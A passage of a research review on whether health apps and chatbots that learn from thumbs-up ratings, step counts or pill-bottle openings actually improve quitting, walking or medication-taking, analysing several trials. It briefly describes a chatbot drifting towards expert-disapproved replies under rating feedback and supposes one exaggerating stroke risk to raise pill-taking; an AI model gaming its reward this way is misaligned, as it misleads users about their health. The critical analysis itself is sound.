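| The goal | "I'd accept a higher risk of stroke to be free of the dizziness." | The user, once they know the risks | Accept the decision and offer to help them discuss it with the prescriber |
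| The content, because of the user's circumstances | "My doctor told me to stop," or "The clinic has no appointments for a month." | Mostly the user | Change the advice, for instance by suggesting a pharmacist |
| The content, because of a medical belief | "I would feel it if my blood pressure were high." | Medical evidence | Keep the advice and explain why the belief is mistaken |
| The delivery | "Stop lecturing me." | The user | Shorten, reword or reschedule the message, but keep the warning |

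To tell these apart, a developer can ask what change would satisfy the user. A user who would accept the same advice in other words or at another time objects to the delivery. A user who would accept different advice with the same aim, such as calling a pharmacist instead of the clinic, objects to the content. A user who would accept no advice aimed at controlling their blood pressure rejects the goal.

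Many of the complaints in Srinivas and colleagues' study were about how the advice was delivered, since the same expert instructions did well once the chatbot stopped asking so many questions. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study reacted mainly to content, because some replies endorsed their behaviour and others criticised it. The survey in Fenton and colleagues' study covered mostly delivery, which may be one reason patient satisfaction can accompany good care in some studies and bad outcomes in others.

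Rewording a message can unintentionally change its content. "Call your prescriber or pharmacist today" and "You might mention this at your next appointment" differ in tone, but also in what the user will do and when. To change only the delivery, a rewrite must give the user the same facts and the same next step.

People may also blame the delivery when they object to the content. "You're so preachy" can mean that the message was preachy, or that the user didn't want to hear it in any form. In an experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote both endorsing and critical replies in a warm, human style and in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how people rated a reply's quality, but whether the reply was endorsing or critical did. If a developer makes a firm reply gentler and it still gets as many thumbs-downs, users are probably objecting to the advice itself or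 to its goal.

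## Did choosing stop-smoking messages by user ratings help more people quit?

Researchers have run three randomised trials in which software used ratings to choose stop-smoking messages for some participants but not others. None found that using ratings helped more people quit. In one trial, the people whose messages depended on ratings did worse by one way of counting. All three trials have serious weaknesses, so they can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

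The smoking trials are still the closest test so far of how learning from people's reactions affects their health. OpenAI and Meta recorded how users reacted to a chatbot but not how their health changed, and the users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were simulated. The smoking trials used real people's ratings and measured quitting, an outcome that matters to the participants. Both groups in each trial also received messages from the same pool, so they differed mainly in which messages each person got and when. With separate pools, one group might have quit more often because its messages were better written.

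Without ratings, developers usually use *rule-based tailoring*, in which experts write rules that match messages to a user's profile. For example, a rule might send advice on choosing a quit date to people who are thinking of quitting, and advice on cravings to people who have just quit. A *recommender system* instead predicts how the user would rate each message and favours those with high predicted ratings, much as shopping and film sites do.

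The two larger trials measured quitting as *7-day abstinence*, which means not having smoked even a puff in the past seven days. By this measure, someone who quit last week counts as abstinent, but someone who had a cigarette yesterday after five months without smoking does not.

### How collaborative filtering works

*Collaborative filtering* predicts one person's ratings from other people's. *Impact of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation* (Sadasivam, Borglund and colleagues, 2016) describes its simplest form, the nearest-neighbour method. The software finds earlier users whose ratings of the same messages were similar to the new user's, then sends the new user a message those earlier users liked.

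Suppose Dana gives high ratings to two messages about saving money and a low one to a message about lung cancer. Several earlier users did the same, and they also liked a tip about keeping your hands busy after dinner, so the software sends Dana that tip next. The software needs no information about the messages' topics to do this. But Dana's low rating doesn't show whether she disliked the cancer message because it was useless or because it frightened her.

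Sadasivam and colleagues tested several methods and chose a more elaborate one called Bayesian probabilistic matrix factorisation. It gives every user and every message a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together:

predicted rating = u₁ × m₁ + u₂ × m₂ + …

The u's are the user's numbers and the m's are the message's. If Dana's numbers are 2 and 1, a message with the numbers 1.5 and 1 has a predicted rating of 4, and a message with 0.5 and 2 has a predicted rating of 3. The software finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings it already has. "Bayesian" means that it keeps a range of plausible values for each number and averages over them, which helps when a user has rated only a few messages.

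A recommender needs some ratings before it can start. Sadasivam and colleagues asked 846 current and former smokers to rate 20 messages each, which produced 16,920 ratings of 261 messages, or about 65 per message.

### PERSPeCT

Sadasivam and colleagues tested their recommender, PERSPeCT, on 120 smokers in 2014 and 2015. They randomly assigned 74 people to the recommender and 46 to rule-based tailoring, which matched messages to how ready each person was to quit. Rule-based tailoring was a strong comparison because, in an earlier trial with 900 smokers, the odds of quitting were 1.7 times as high for people who received messages chosen this way as for people who received none. PERSPeCT also followed the readiness rule and used ratings only to choose among the messages that the rule allowed.

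Everyone got a daily email and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "This message influences me to QUIT smoking." The recommender group's average rating was at least 4 on 73% of days, compared with 44% for the group with rule-based tailoring. The recommender therefore seemed to succeed at choosing messages that users would rate highly.

These percentages make the improvement look bigger than it was. During the first 12 days, the average rating was 4.10 with the recommender and 3.86 with rules. Later the averages were 4.05 and 3.98, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Because both averages were close to 4, a small gap could put a day's average above 4 for one group and below it for the other.

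The statistical test also compared the groups' ratings day by day, although the same people supplied the ratings each day. If the recommender group happened to include more people who rate generously, its average would have been higher on most days whatever messages it received. The reported P value of .02 therefore overstates the evidence that PERSPeCT raised ratings.

After 30 days, 36% of the recommender group and 32% of the other group said they had stopped smoking for a day or longer in an attempt to quit. These figures include people who stopped for a day and then started again, so they don't show how many quit for good. If the two methods worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 70% of the time (P = .70). Only 89 people answered this question, and a rough calculation from their answers gives a 95% confidence interval from 16 percentage points worse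 with the recommender to 24 points better, which is too wide to show which method worked better.

More people in the recommender group said that the messages as a whole had influenced them to quit (79%, compared with 62%), though this difference could also be due to chance (P = .07). The trial was far too small to show whether PERSPeCT's messages actually had more influence.

### Smoker-to-Smoker

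The same research group then ran a much larger trial, Smoker-to-Smoker, which enrolled 1,487 people in the United States between 2017 and 2019. *Effect of a Machine Learning Recommender System and Viral Peer Marketing Intervention* (Faro, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 741 people to a recommender and 746 to standard messages, again chosen by readiness to quit. The recommender started with ratings from about 900 earlier participants and kept learning from new ones.

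After six months, 146 of the 412 people in the recommender group who answered the final survey were abstinent (35.4%), compared with 156 of 389 in the standard group (40.1%). After adjustment for sex and education, the odds of quitting were 0.81 times as high with the recommender (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.08). Given the standard group's rate of 40.1%, that interval corresponds to a quit rate between about 29% and 42% with the recommender. Among people who answered, the recommender might have done considerably worse than the rules or very slightly better, but a large benefit is unlikely. People in the recommender group cut down by an average of 8.9 cigarettes a day, compared with 9.9 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance.

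The trial also tested tools for inviting friends and relatives to join. The recommender group had the lower quit rate both among people who had these tools (43.4%, compared with 46.3%) and among people who didn't (27.5%, compared with 34.2%). The tools therefore don't seem to have masked a benefit of the recommender.

The trial's main weakness is that 686 people (46% of those enrolled) never answered the final survey. When Faro and colleagues counted all of them as smokers, the quit rates were 19.7% with the recommender and 20.9% with standard messages, which was still not a significant difference. But nobody knows how many of the missing people were smoking. If 20% of those missing from the recommender group had quit and only 10% of those missing from the standard group had, the overall quit rates would be about 29% with the recommender and 26% with standard messages. Similar numbers went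 missing from both groups, so there is no particular reason to expect such a difference, but the trial can't rule it out.

### Did the recommender get a fair test?

Faro and colleagues point out that the recommender was compared with a method that already worked, and that ratings from 900 people are very few compared with what large companies use. The recommender also received few ratings during the trial. Chen, Houston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the use of a recommender system for selecting optimal messages*, followed 731 people from the recommender group, who on average received 59 messages and rated 13. Thirty-eight percent rated none.

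Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the way the software handled unrated messages may not have been the best design. If a user didn't rate a message, the software was supposed to send the same one again the next time. Since the average participant left 46 of 59 messages unrated, it may have repeated many messages, and someone who never rated anything could have got the same email for six months. The recommender could therefore have lost to the standard messages because it was repetitive, even if ratings are a good guide to what helps.

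The ratings gave the software little to learn from. Of the people who rated at least one message, 37% described every message they rated as influential. If someone gives nearly everything a 4 or a 5, a recommender can't learn much about which message to send next. Chen and colleagues suggest using a scale from 1 to 10 instead of their five-point scale, but a thumbs-up would be even coarser than five points.

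The researchers offer some evidence that the recommender chose better messages after low ratings. They looked at 246 people who had rated a message 3 or lower and had also rated the next one. For 58% of these people, the message after a low rating scored higher at least 80% of the time. But this would often happen without any learning. If a user gives a 4 or a 5 to nine out of ten messages picked at random, a message that follows a low rating will score higher about 90% of the time. To show that the recommender had improved its choices, the researchers would need to compare the 58% with the same measure for people whose messages it didn't choose.

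Faro and colleagues compared the groups on smoking but not on ratings, so it is unclear whether the recommender raised ratings at all. If it did so without raising quitting, ratings are a poor target; otherwise, the software was poor at picking messages that users would rate highly.

### Why people who gave high ratings quit more often

Within the recommender group, ratings were strongly linked to quitting. Chen and colleagues sorted the 731 people into categories by the average rating they gave and compared how many in each category were abstinent at six months.

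| Average rating | People | Abstinent at six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or below | 55 | 10.9% |
| Above 3, up to 4 | 138 | 20.3% |
| Above 4, up to 4.5 | 96 | 25.0% |
| Above 4.5 | 163 | 32.5% |
| Never rated a message | 279 | 12.5% |

People in the table who gave the highest ratings were about three times as likely to quit as those who gave the lowest. But in the trial they came from, a system that chose messages by predicted ratings did no better than rules. Both results can be true because the table compares different people, as the averages for Ana and Ben did, while the trial compares two ways of choosing messages. The table alone therefore doesn't show that sending messages people rate more highly would help more of them quit.

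Motivation alone could explain why users who gave higher ratings quit more often. Suppose the messages have no effect on quitting. Half of the users are determined to quit, and they rate messages 4.7 on average and quit at a rate of 35%. The other half are less motivated, and they rate messages 3 on average and quit at a rate of 12%. A table of ratings against quitting would then look much like the real one. If a better recommender raised everybody's ratings by 0.2, the overall quit rate would still be 23.5%.

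Chen and colleagues' analysis of ratings doesn't rule this out, because it adjusted for race, the number of messages received and whether people had unsubscribed, but not for how determined they were to quit at the start. Ratings also seem to have depended partly on who gave them. African American participants gave slightly higher ratings than others, and college graduates gave slightly lower ones.

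Quitting could also raise ratings. The averages cover the whole six months, so they include ratings from people who had already stopped smoking. Someone who quit in the second month might well credit the messages and give them a 5 from then on.

Chen and colleagues counted everyone who didn't answer the final survey as a smoker, which is common in this field but probably also adds to the pattern. People who gave higher ratings were more likely to answer, so the study recorded more of their quitting. Suppose 35% of people at every rating level had really quit, and 40% of the low raters and 75% of the high raters answered the survey. The recorded quit rates would be 14% for low raters and 26% for high raters.

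Counting people who didn't answer the final survey as smokers has the clearest effect when people are sorted by how often they rated messages. Chen and colleagues report abstinence of 27.0% among people who rated more than 60% of their messages and 12.5% among those who never rated any. But 95.3% of the frequent raters answered the survey, compared with 29.4% of those who never rated. Among only the people who answered, those who never rated had the higher quit rate, about 35 of 82 (43%) compared with about 40 of 141 frequent raters (28%). The few people who ignored every request for a rating but still answered the survey are probably unusual, so this doesn't mean that ignoring the requests helps people quit. The link between rating and quitting depends heavily on what one assumes about the missing people.

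Dropout can't easily explain the rise from 25.0% to 32.5% in the table, because the share of people who answered the survey stopped rising once the average rating passed 4.5. The cause could be motivation or chance, or the messages may have helped the people who found them influential. Chen and colleagues say they can't establish what caused what.

### A trial in Taiwan

Hors-Fraile, Candel and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Collective Intelligence in Health Recommender Systems for Smoking Cessation*, tested choosing messages by user ratings in a stop-smoking app in Taiwan. For all 371 participants, the app first used rules to remove messages that didn't fit the user's profile, such as their sex, age, quit date or daily number of cigarettes. For 181 people, it then picked at random among the remaining messages that it had sent them least often. For the other 190, it favoured messages that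 similar users had rated highly, judging similarity by people's answers to up to 60 questions about themselves. This method is a variant of collaborative filtering called demographic filtering.

Users could rate each message from one to five stars for relevance and usefulness. The average was 3.84 when the app chose messages by rules alone and 4.19 when it also used ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .35). So using ratings didn't clearly help the app choose messages that people liked more.

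The result depends on how the researchers counted abstinence. Based on each person's last report, 54% were abstinent when the app used rules alone, compared with 30.2% when it also used ratings (P = .023). When the researchers averaged reports from different periods of the six months, the figures were 48.8% and 37.9%, and the difference was not significant (P = .123). The difference was also not significant when they counted people who had sent no report as smokers.

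The 24-point gap in the last reports is weak evidence of harm. Users decided when to report, and the researchers received only 373 reports from 371 people in six months, so someone's "last report" could date from the first week. People in the rules-only group also sent more reports and used the app on more days, so the two groups' reports may come from different kinds of people. The last report was also one of several measures of the outcome, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance.

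Hors-Fraile and colleagues suggest how ratings could have done harm. One of their messages congratulates the user on no longer supporting an industry that exploits children, and describes child labourers handling toxic substances on tobacco farms. A user might hate being reminded of this and give the message one star, yet be more determined not to smoke. The app would then send the message to fewer people, whereas an app that chose messages at random would keep sending it. The researchers couldn't check whether this happened, because they couldn't trace which message had received which score.

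Choosing messages by ratings is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the app had few ratings to use. Only 57 people gave any, and their 843 ratings came to fewer than three for each of the 311 messages. PERSPeCT started with about 65 per message. A message that nobody had rated received a middling score, so much of the choice must have been close to random, even in the group whose messages were supposed to be chosen by ratings. The app also added up a message's ratings, weighted by how similar the raters were to the user, instead of averaging them. Unless its later rescaling corrected for this, a message could get a high score simply because many people had rated it.

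The trial is therefore a poor test of whether ratings help or harm. Hors-Fraile and colleagues still recommend that future systems consider whether the messages people received helped them stay off cigarettes, as well as how much people appreciated them.

### What carries over to thumbs and chatbots

The smokers in PERSPeCT and Smoker-to-Smoker rated how much a message influenced them to quit, whereas a thumbs-up usually means something vaguer. A smoker could find a picture of a diseased lung horrible and still give it a 5 for influence. Ratings of influence should therefore be a better guide to useful advice than ratings of enjoyment. A failure to increase quitting with them is a discouraging sign for training on ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

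But the two kinds of rating may not differ much in practice. Before building PERSPeCT, Sadasivam and colleagues had 100 current or former smokers rate messages on influence, emotional response, relevance and preference. The answers seemed to provide such similar information that the researchers kept only the question about influence. People asked whether a message will change their behaviour may largely base their answer on whether they like it. They are also predicting their own behaviour, and the user who feels fine without blood-pressure tablets may predict that badly too.

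A bigger difference from chatbots is that people had checked the messages in advance. Experts wrote many of the messages in the PERSPeCT pool, and the researchers reviewed the rest, which came from smokers and former smokers. No message said that one cigarette wouldn't hurt. At worst, the recommender could choose a pleasant tip over an unpleasant warning when both were sensible, so the trials can't show whether learning from ratings leads a system to give dishonest advice. Vetting the messages guards against that. A chatbot writes its own replies, and the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment moved towards replies that no expert would have approved.

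The shared pool of messages also limits how much a recommender could help. If the best message for a person raises their chance of quitting by only one percentage point more than a typical message, even perfect selection can't add more than that point each time. The trials may have found no benefit because all the messages were about equally useful. A chatbot has far more freedom in what it writes, so it could do more good or more harm.

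All the quit rates are self-reported. Faro and colleagues offered participants who reported quitting $50 to take a saliva test for nicotine exposure, but too few took it for a useful analysis. False reports of quitting would favour one method only if they were more common in one group. This could happen if people who like an app's messages feel they ought to report success, but there is no evidence of it here.

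No trial measured both ratings and quitting well. Only PERSPeCT reported a rise in ratings, and it was too small to detect a realistic change in quitting. Smoker-to-Smoker was big enough that its results make a large benefit unlikely, at least among those who answered, but it didn't compare ratings. Together, the results are consistent with higher ratings not leading to more quitting, and they give developers no reason to assume that messages with higher ratings will help people more.

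### Adapt2Quit

A newer trial, Adapt2Quit, fixes several of these problems. *Testing a Machine Learning–Based Adaptive Motivational System for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Smokers (Adapt2Quit)* (Kamberi, Weitz and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The participants were 757 smokers, whom the researchers identified as disadvantaged mainly by their health insurance. PERSPeCT had given the researchers some reason to focus on this group. Among PERSPeCT's 49 less educated participants, the average rating was at least 4 on 77% of days with the recommender, compared with 23% with rules. Tastes also seem to vary with education. Only three of the 20 messages rated highest by people without a high-school education were among the top 20 for college graduates.

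In Adapt2Quit, people in the recommender group rate five messages at the start, so the software has some information about each person. It then sends a new text message every time, even if the user hasn't rated the last one, which avoids the repetition in Smoker-to-Smoker. The researchers also ask people who say they have quit to take a breath test for carbon monoxide, a gas in cigarette smoke.

Both the control group and the recommender group are offered a referral to a telephone quitline and asked whether they are smoking, but only the recommender group also gets motivational texts. If more people in that group quit, the texts probably helped, but the same texts chosen by rules might have helped just as much. The research group's earlier trial with 900 smokers had already found that rule-based messages work better than none.

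Syfrah's *NCT04720625* (2021), a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives March 2025 as the completion date and lists no results. When the results appear, they will show whether this kind of texting helps people with low incomes stop smoking. To find out whether the ratings contributed, the researchers would have needed a third group that received texts chosen from the same pool by rules instead of ratings.

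## What happens when an app learns from steps and pill-taking instead of approval?

The smoking trials used people's ratings to choose messages. An app can instead use what people do after receiving a message, such as how far they walk or whether they open a pill bottle. In small trials, people using apps like this walked more or took more of their tablets, though it is often unclear how much of the improvement came from the app's learning. There is much less evidence that they became healthier. Behaviour data also doesn't show when people are tiring of the messages, which a thumbs-down might.

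### How the app learns

A health app aims for a *distal outcome*, a later result such as fewer heart attacks or not smoking at six months. Such results take too long to arrive for the app to learn from them, so it uses a *proximal outcome*, a result measured soon after a message, such as steps in the next 30 minutes. *Thompson sampling for zero-inflated count outcomes* (2023) describes the usual strategy as improving distal outcomes by optimising proximal ones.

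At each *decision point*, such as lunchtime on a weekday, the app uses its data on the user's situation to decide whether to send a message and which one. It then records the proximal outcome, such as steps or pill-taking, and updates its estimate of what works.

The usual algorithm for this is a *contextual bandit*. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because its task resembles that of a gambler choosing between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. "Contextual" means that the best choice can depend on the circumstances. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm of this kind for HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. The reward is the logarithm of the user's step count in the 30 minutes after the app decides whether to suggest a walk, so the algorithm learns about percentage changes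 in walking.

Here is a simplified update with invented numbers. The app starts with an estimate *m* of how much a suggestion raises log steps, and a variance *v* that expresses its uncertainty. It then observes a difference *d* between the average log steps with and without a suggestion, and *e* is the variance of that difference due to chance. The updated estimate is

new m = (m / v + d / e) / (1 / v + 1 / e)

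new v = 1 / (1 / v + 1 / e)

Suppose *m* is 0.10 (about 11% more steps) and *v* is 0.04, both at home and at work. In each place, the app has made a suggestion on 20 occasions and made none on 20 others, so *e* is about 0.10.

| | At home | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference in log steps | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| New estimate | +0.186 (20% more steps) | +0.014 (1% more steps) |
| Chance that a suggestion helps, before these data | 69% | 69% |
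| Chance that a suggestion helps, after these data | 86% | 53% |

With *Thompson sampling*, the app sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that the suggestion helps. It therefore sends more suggestions at home and fewer at work, but keeps testing both. Liao and colleagues keep the probability between 10% and 80%, so the 86% would become 80%. The real algorithm updates every night and estimates the effects of location, recent messages and other factors together instead of treating each place separately.

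An app that learns from step counts could overestimate the effect of its suggestions if it sent most of them at lunchtime, when people walk to buy food anyway. Liao and colleagues correct for this by using the known probability of sending each suggestion. Their estimate of the effect stays unbiased even if the app's model of how much a person would have walked without a suggestion is wrong, as long as its model of the effect is correct.

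### HeartSteps

Researchers used an earlier version of HeartSteps, which did no learning, to test whether the suggestions worked. They ran a *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises each participant again every time the app could send a message. Comparing the same person with and without a message avoids the problem with Ana and Ben's averages, which mixed the effect of a message with differences between people.

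The trial enrolled 44 adults for six weeks. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (Seewald, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports that 37 completed it, which gave 7,770 decision points at five a day. At each one, if the person was available, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.6. Some suggestions encouraged walking, and others, called anti-sedentary suggestions, encouraged breaking up a long period of sitting. A wristband counted steps for the next 30 minutes. A window of 5 or 15 minutes would have been too short for people to act on a suggestion, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021).

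The main results come from *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019). Without a suggestion, people took an average of 253 steps in the half hour.

| | Average over six weeks | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Any suggestion | +14% (35 steps, p = .06) | +66% (167 steps, p < .01) |
| Walking suggestion | +24% (59 steps, p = .02) | +107% (271 steps, p < .01) |
| Anti-sedentary suggestion | No detectable effect | Not reported |

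The researchers randomised who received the walking suggestions and when, which let them show that the suggestions made people walk more. But the average gain was less than a minute of walking, and the effect faded. By day 29, Seewald and colleagues could no longer detect it. An app that learned only from the first week would badly overestimate how well its messages work in the fifth.

The result for anti-sedentary suggestions is harder to interpret. Someone who stands up and stretches has roughly followed the suggestion but hardly added to their step count. An app rewarded for steps would learn to drop these suggestions whether or not breaking up long periods of sitting is good for people.

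### Thumbs and steps in the same trial

HeartSteps also let people rate each suggestion with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the phone's lock screen. The trial therefore collected both ratings and behaviour for the same messages, a rare chance to see whether the two agree. *A Micro-randomized Trial of HeartSteps, an mHealth Intervention for Increasing Physical Activity*, MedPath's copy of the trial's ClinicalTrials.gov entry, lists these ratings of usefulness as a secondary outcome.

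No published analysis seems to compare the ratings with the steps. The registry entry doesn't show that the researchers planned one from the start. They submitted the entry about a year and a half after the trial ended, according to the dates in another copy of it, Syfrah (2017).

HeartSteps randomised the suggestions but not the ratings, so comparing ratings directly with step counts could mislead. A person who is about to go out anyway may be more likely to give a walking suggestion a thumbs-up, which could link thumbs-up to extra steps even if the suggestion did nothing. It would be better to compare each message type's approval rate with its randomised effect on steps. If people preferred the anti-sedentary suggestions, for example, an app trained on the ratings would have sent more of them, even though they had no detectable effect on walking.

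Missing ratings would still be a problem. When someone left a suggestion unrated, Seewald and colleagues could not tell whether that person had seen it. According to the registry entry, a de-identified dataset will be shared, so another research group could attempt the analysis.

### App use and message wording

Some developers measure activity in the app as a proxy for healthy behaviour. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes an app that helps people choose food with less salt. Its algorithm receives a reward when the user opens the app within 30 minutes of a decision point, such as arriving at a restaurant. But people can look up the low-salt dishes and then order something else.

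HeartSteps II, a year-long micro-randomised trial, offers some evidence on how app use relates to walking. It recruited overweight, sedentary adults and used a learning algorithm to decide when to send them walking suggestions (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*). In *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues (2025) modelled the daily records of ten participants, chosen partly because their data were fairly complete.

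For all ten participants, each extra message predicted about 13 to 26 more page views in the app. For four of the five Hispanic or Latino participants, more page views predicted more walking. The reported size of this second association is not believable if taken literally, because each page view would predict at least 6.7 extra steps per minute, or about 4,000 over ten hours. The units may not be what they seem. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people may open the app after a walk to check their step count. And people who provide complete data for a year are probably the least likely to find an app annoying.

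The wording of messages may matter less than developers hope. The VALENTINE trial tested activity texts for people in cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised exercise and education programme for heart patients. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, 2026) reports on 108 participants over six months and 70,552 random decisions to send a text or not. In the first month, a text raised steps over the next hour by 17% among Fitbit users (95% confidence interval 7% to 28%) and by 10% among Apple Watch users (−1% to 20%).

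No feature of the texts consistently changed this response. About half of them used the person's preferred name, and these did about 1% worse than texts without it on both devices. The confidence intervals rule out a benefit larger than about 6%. Texts that promoted walking did 8% better than anti-sedentary ones on the Apple Watch, at the edge of statistical significance, and no better on the Fitbit. VALENTINE picked texts at random from those that suited the time, weather and stage of rehabilitation, so it didn't test a learning algorithm. But the result fits the possibility, also raised by the smoking trials, that most sensible texts work about equally well.

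### Pill bottles

Pill-taking is closer than walking to the case of the user who stopped their tablets. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports on REINFORCE, a trial with 60 people who had type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar. Everyone received an electronic pill bottle for each of their oral diabetes drugs, and the cap recorded when they opened it. For six months, a contextual bandit chose a daily text for 29 of them, while the other 31 received no motivational texts.

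The bandit's reward was the share of the previous day's doses the person had taken, as recorded by the bottles. For each text, the bandit chose whether to mention the benefits of taking the tablets or the dangers of missing them, whether to report how many days the person had taken them that week, whether to refer to loved ones, whether to give information or a simple reminder, and whether to ask a question. The researchers had written all 128 texts in advance.

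People who got the texts took an average of 74.3% of their doses, compared with 67.7% in the other group. Adjusting for differences between the groups at the start widened the gap to 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1, p = .047). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large.

Without the adjustment, the gap is only 6.6 points, and a rough calculation from the published spread of results gives a confidence interval from about −9 to 22. The researchers had legitimate reasons to adjust, such as more people in the texting group taking several diabetes drugs. But with 60 participants, a result that depends this much on the adjustment is fragile. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 12.5 points between patients and found about 30, so the trial was much less precise than they intended.

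REINFORCE also can't show whether the learning helped. Lauffenburger and colleagues didn't include a comparison group that got generic texts, and they acknowledge they can't separate the benefit of personalising the messages from the benefit of getting any. They cite an earlier trial with 27 diabetes patients in which texts chosen by reinforcement learning led to more activity and lower blood sugar than weekly generic texts, but that trial was even smaller.

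Over the six months, the bandit went from favouring warnings about missed doses to sending more messages about the benefits of taking medication. Nobody was rating the messages, so an app can move away from warnings without trying to please anyone. It is unclear whether the change was an improvement. People took 81.1% of their doses on days with a warning and 76.1% on days with a positive message, but the bandit had decided who got which message and when, so this comparison can't show which kind worked better.

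### A trial with random messages as the comparison

DIAMANTE, a trial of texts about walking, included the comparison group that REINFORCE lacked. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues assigned people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to one of three groups for 24 weeks. One group got texts chosen by a contextual bandit to raise the next day's step count. The second got texts picked at random from the same collection, and the third got only a weekly question about mood.

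| | Steps a day at the start | Gain | Steps a day at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts chosen by the bandit | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Random texts | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question only | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

This is the best evidence so far that learning from behaviour can beat sending the same messages at random. But the size of the benefit is doubtful. The bandit's group started about 500 steps below the group that received random texts and finished only about 50 steps above it, and a group that starts low by chance will tend to rise anyway.

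The bandit also chose "no message" less often than the random method did, which works out to about 1.85 texts a day instead of 1.56. The extra texts may explain some of the difference in gains, but probably not all of it, since people who got random texts gained no more than people who got hardly any.

Aguilera and colleagues analysed 168 people, not the 276 they had planned for, and excluded anyone with less than 28 days of step data. Their statistical model allowed people to differ in how much they walked but not in how quickly their walking changed. The confidence interval for the bandit group's trend (2.45 to 4.78 extra steps each day) is therefore probably too narrow.

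### Mood ratings and chatbot coaches

StayWell, a larger trial by an overlapping research team, had less encouraging results. Its learning algorithm chose mental health tips to raise people's answers to a daily question, "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?" Like a thumbs-up, the answer is a self-report, but people rate their mood rather than the message. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 1,121 adults who received tips chosen by the algorithm, random tips or only the mood question.

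After 60 days, depression symptoms had fallen by 25% and anxiety symptoms by 24% across the whole trial, with no significant difference between the groups. People often join trials like this when they feel bad and then improve on their own, so the fall doesn't show that any of the texts worked. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with milder depression benefited from the algorithm, but the researchers ran that analysis after the main comparison had found no significant difference.

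Language models can write new messages instead of picking them from a list, but it is not yet clear that their coaching changes behaviour for long. *Supplementary Information C*, a set of summaries of chatbot trials, describes a comparison between no programme and two activity programmes that included a chatbot. The difference at six months was 11.74 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week (95% confidence interval −34 to 58).

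At least one recent system has gone back to using approval as its reward. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a bandit chooses the type of message and a language model writes it. The messages are meant to get people to walk more, but the bandit learns from how appropriate, relatable or useful people find each one.

Better evidence may come from My Heart Counts, a large randomised trial of activity coaching by a language model. Its researchers published *Design and Rationale of the My Heart Counts Cardiovascular Health Study* in March 2026. The HeartSteps researchers are also recruiting 60 cardiac rehabilitation patients for a three-month trial called ADAPT, according to TrialX's *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial*. Syfrah lists ADAPT's outcomes as weekly minutes of exercise, step counts and a scale of how exercise makes people feel. The trial could therefore show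 whether people come to enjoy being active as well as do more of it.

### What steps and pill counts miss

Electronic pill bottles record when someone opens them, which doesn't prove that the person took the pill. Lauffenburger and colleagues point to studies in which the bottles' records agreed closely with actual pill-taking. Both groups in REINFORCE used these bottles, so errors should have affected the groups about equally. But an app that keeps sending reminders until the bottle is opened gives people a reason to open it without taking the pill.

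An app that learns from pill-taking can reward the wrong thing even if it counts every pill correctly. If the 84-year-old woman who stopped her blood-pressure tablets because of dizziness starts taking them every day again, the app will record a success, even if she is miserable and her doctor would have agreed to stop them. Her thumbs-down on the reminders might be the only sign that something is wrong.

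Step counts depend on the device. In HeartSteps, the Google Fit app on people's phones consistently recorded fewer steps than their wristbands, perhaps partly because some people carry a phone in a bag. DIAMANTE relied on phones and gave people no instructions about carrying them, so a text that led someone to keep their phone in their pocket would raise their recorded step count just as walking more would.

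Real steps can mislead too. A walk at noon may replace one the person would have taken at six, raising the count for the next half hour but not for the day. A few hundred extra steps may also do little for fitness. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that rewards in this field are often short-term behavioural measures, and that whether optimising them improves lasting health is a separate question.

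Learning from behaviour doesn't keep advice honest either. REINFORCE and DIAMANTE could only send texts that people had written beforehand, but a chatbot rewarded for opened pill bottles might learn that exaggerating the risk of a stroke gets more people to take their tablets. That would be as dishonest as false reassurance, and none of these trials tested for it.

### Messages that people get tired of

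Nagging people can get them to walk more or take their pills today but make them less likely to do so next month. They may *habituate*, responding less to a message as they get used to it, or they may find the messages a burden and stop using the app. Liao and colleagues warn that an algorithm focused on the immediate reward can therefore send too many messages.

In the randomised StayWell trial, people who received only the mood question answered it more often than people who also received tips, which suggests that the tips were a burden. The researchers had expected the most answers from people whose tips the algorithm chose.

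To detect habituation, researchers can check whether a message's effect changes with the number of days a person has been in the trial, as *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) recommends. The HeartSteps researchers used this check to find that the effect faded. The check can't separate boredom from irritation, though, since both would shrink the effect.

Liao and colleagues built burden into the algorithm itself with a running total that they call *dosage*:

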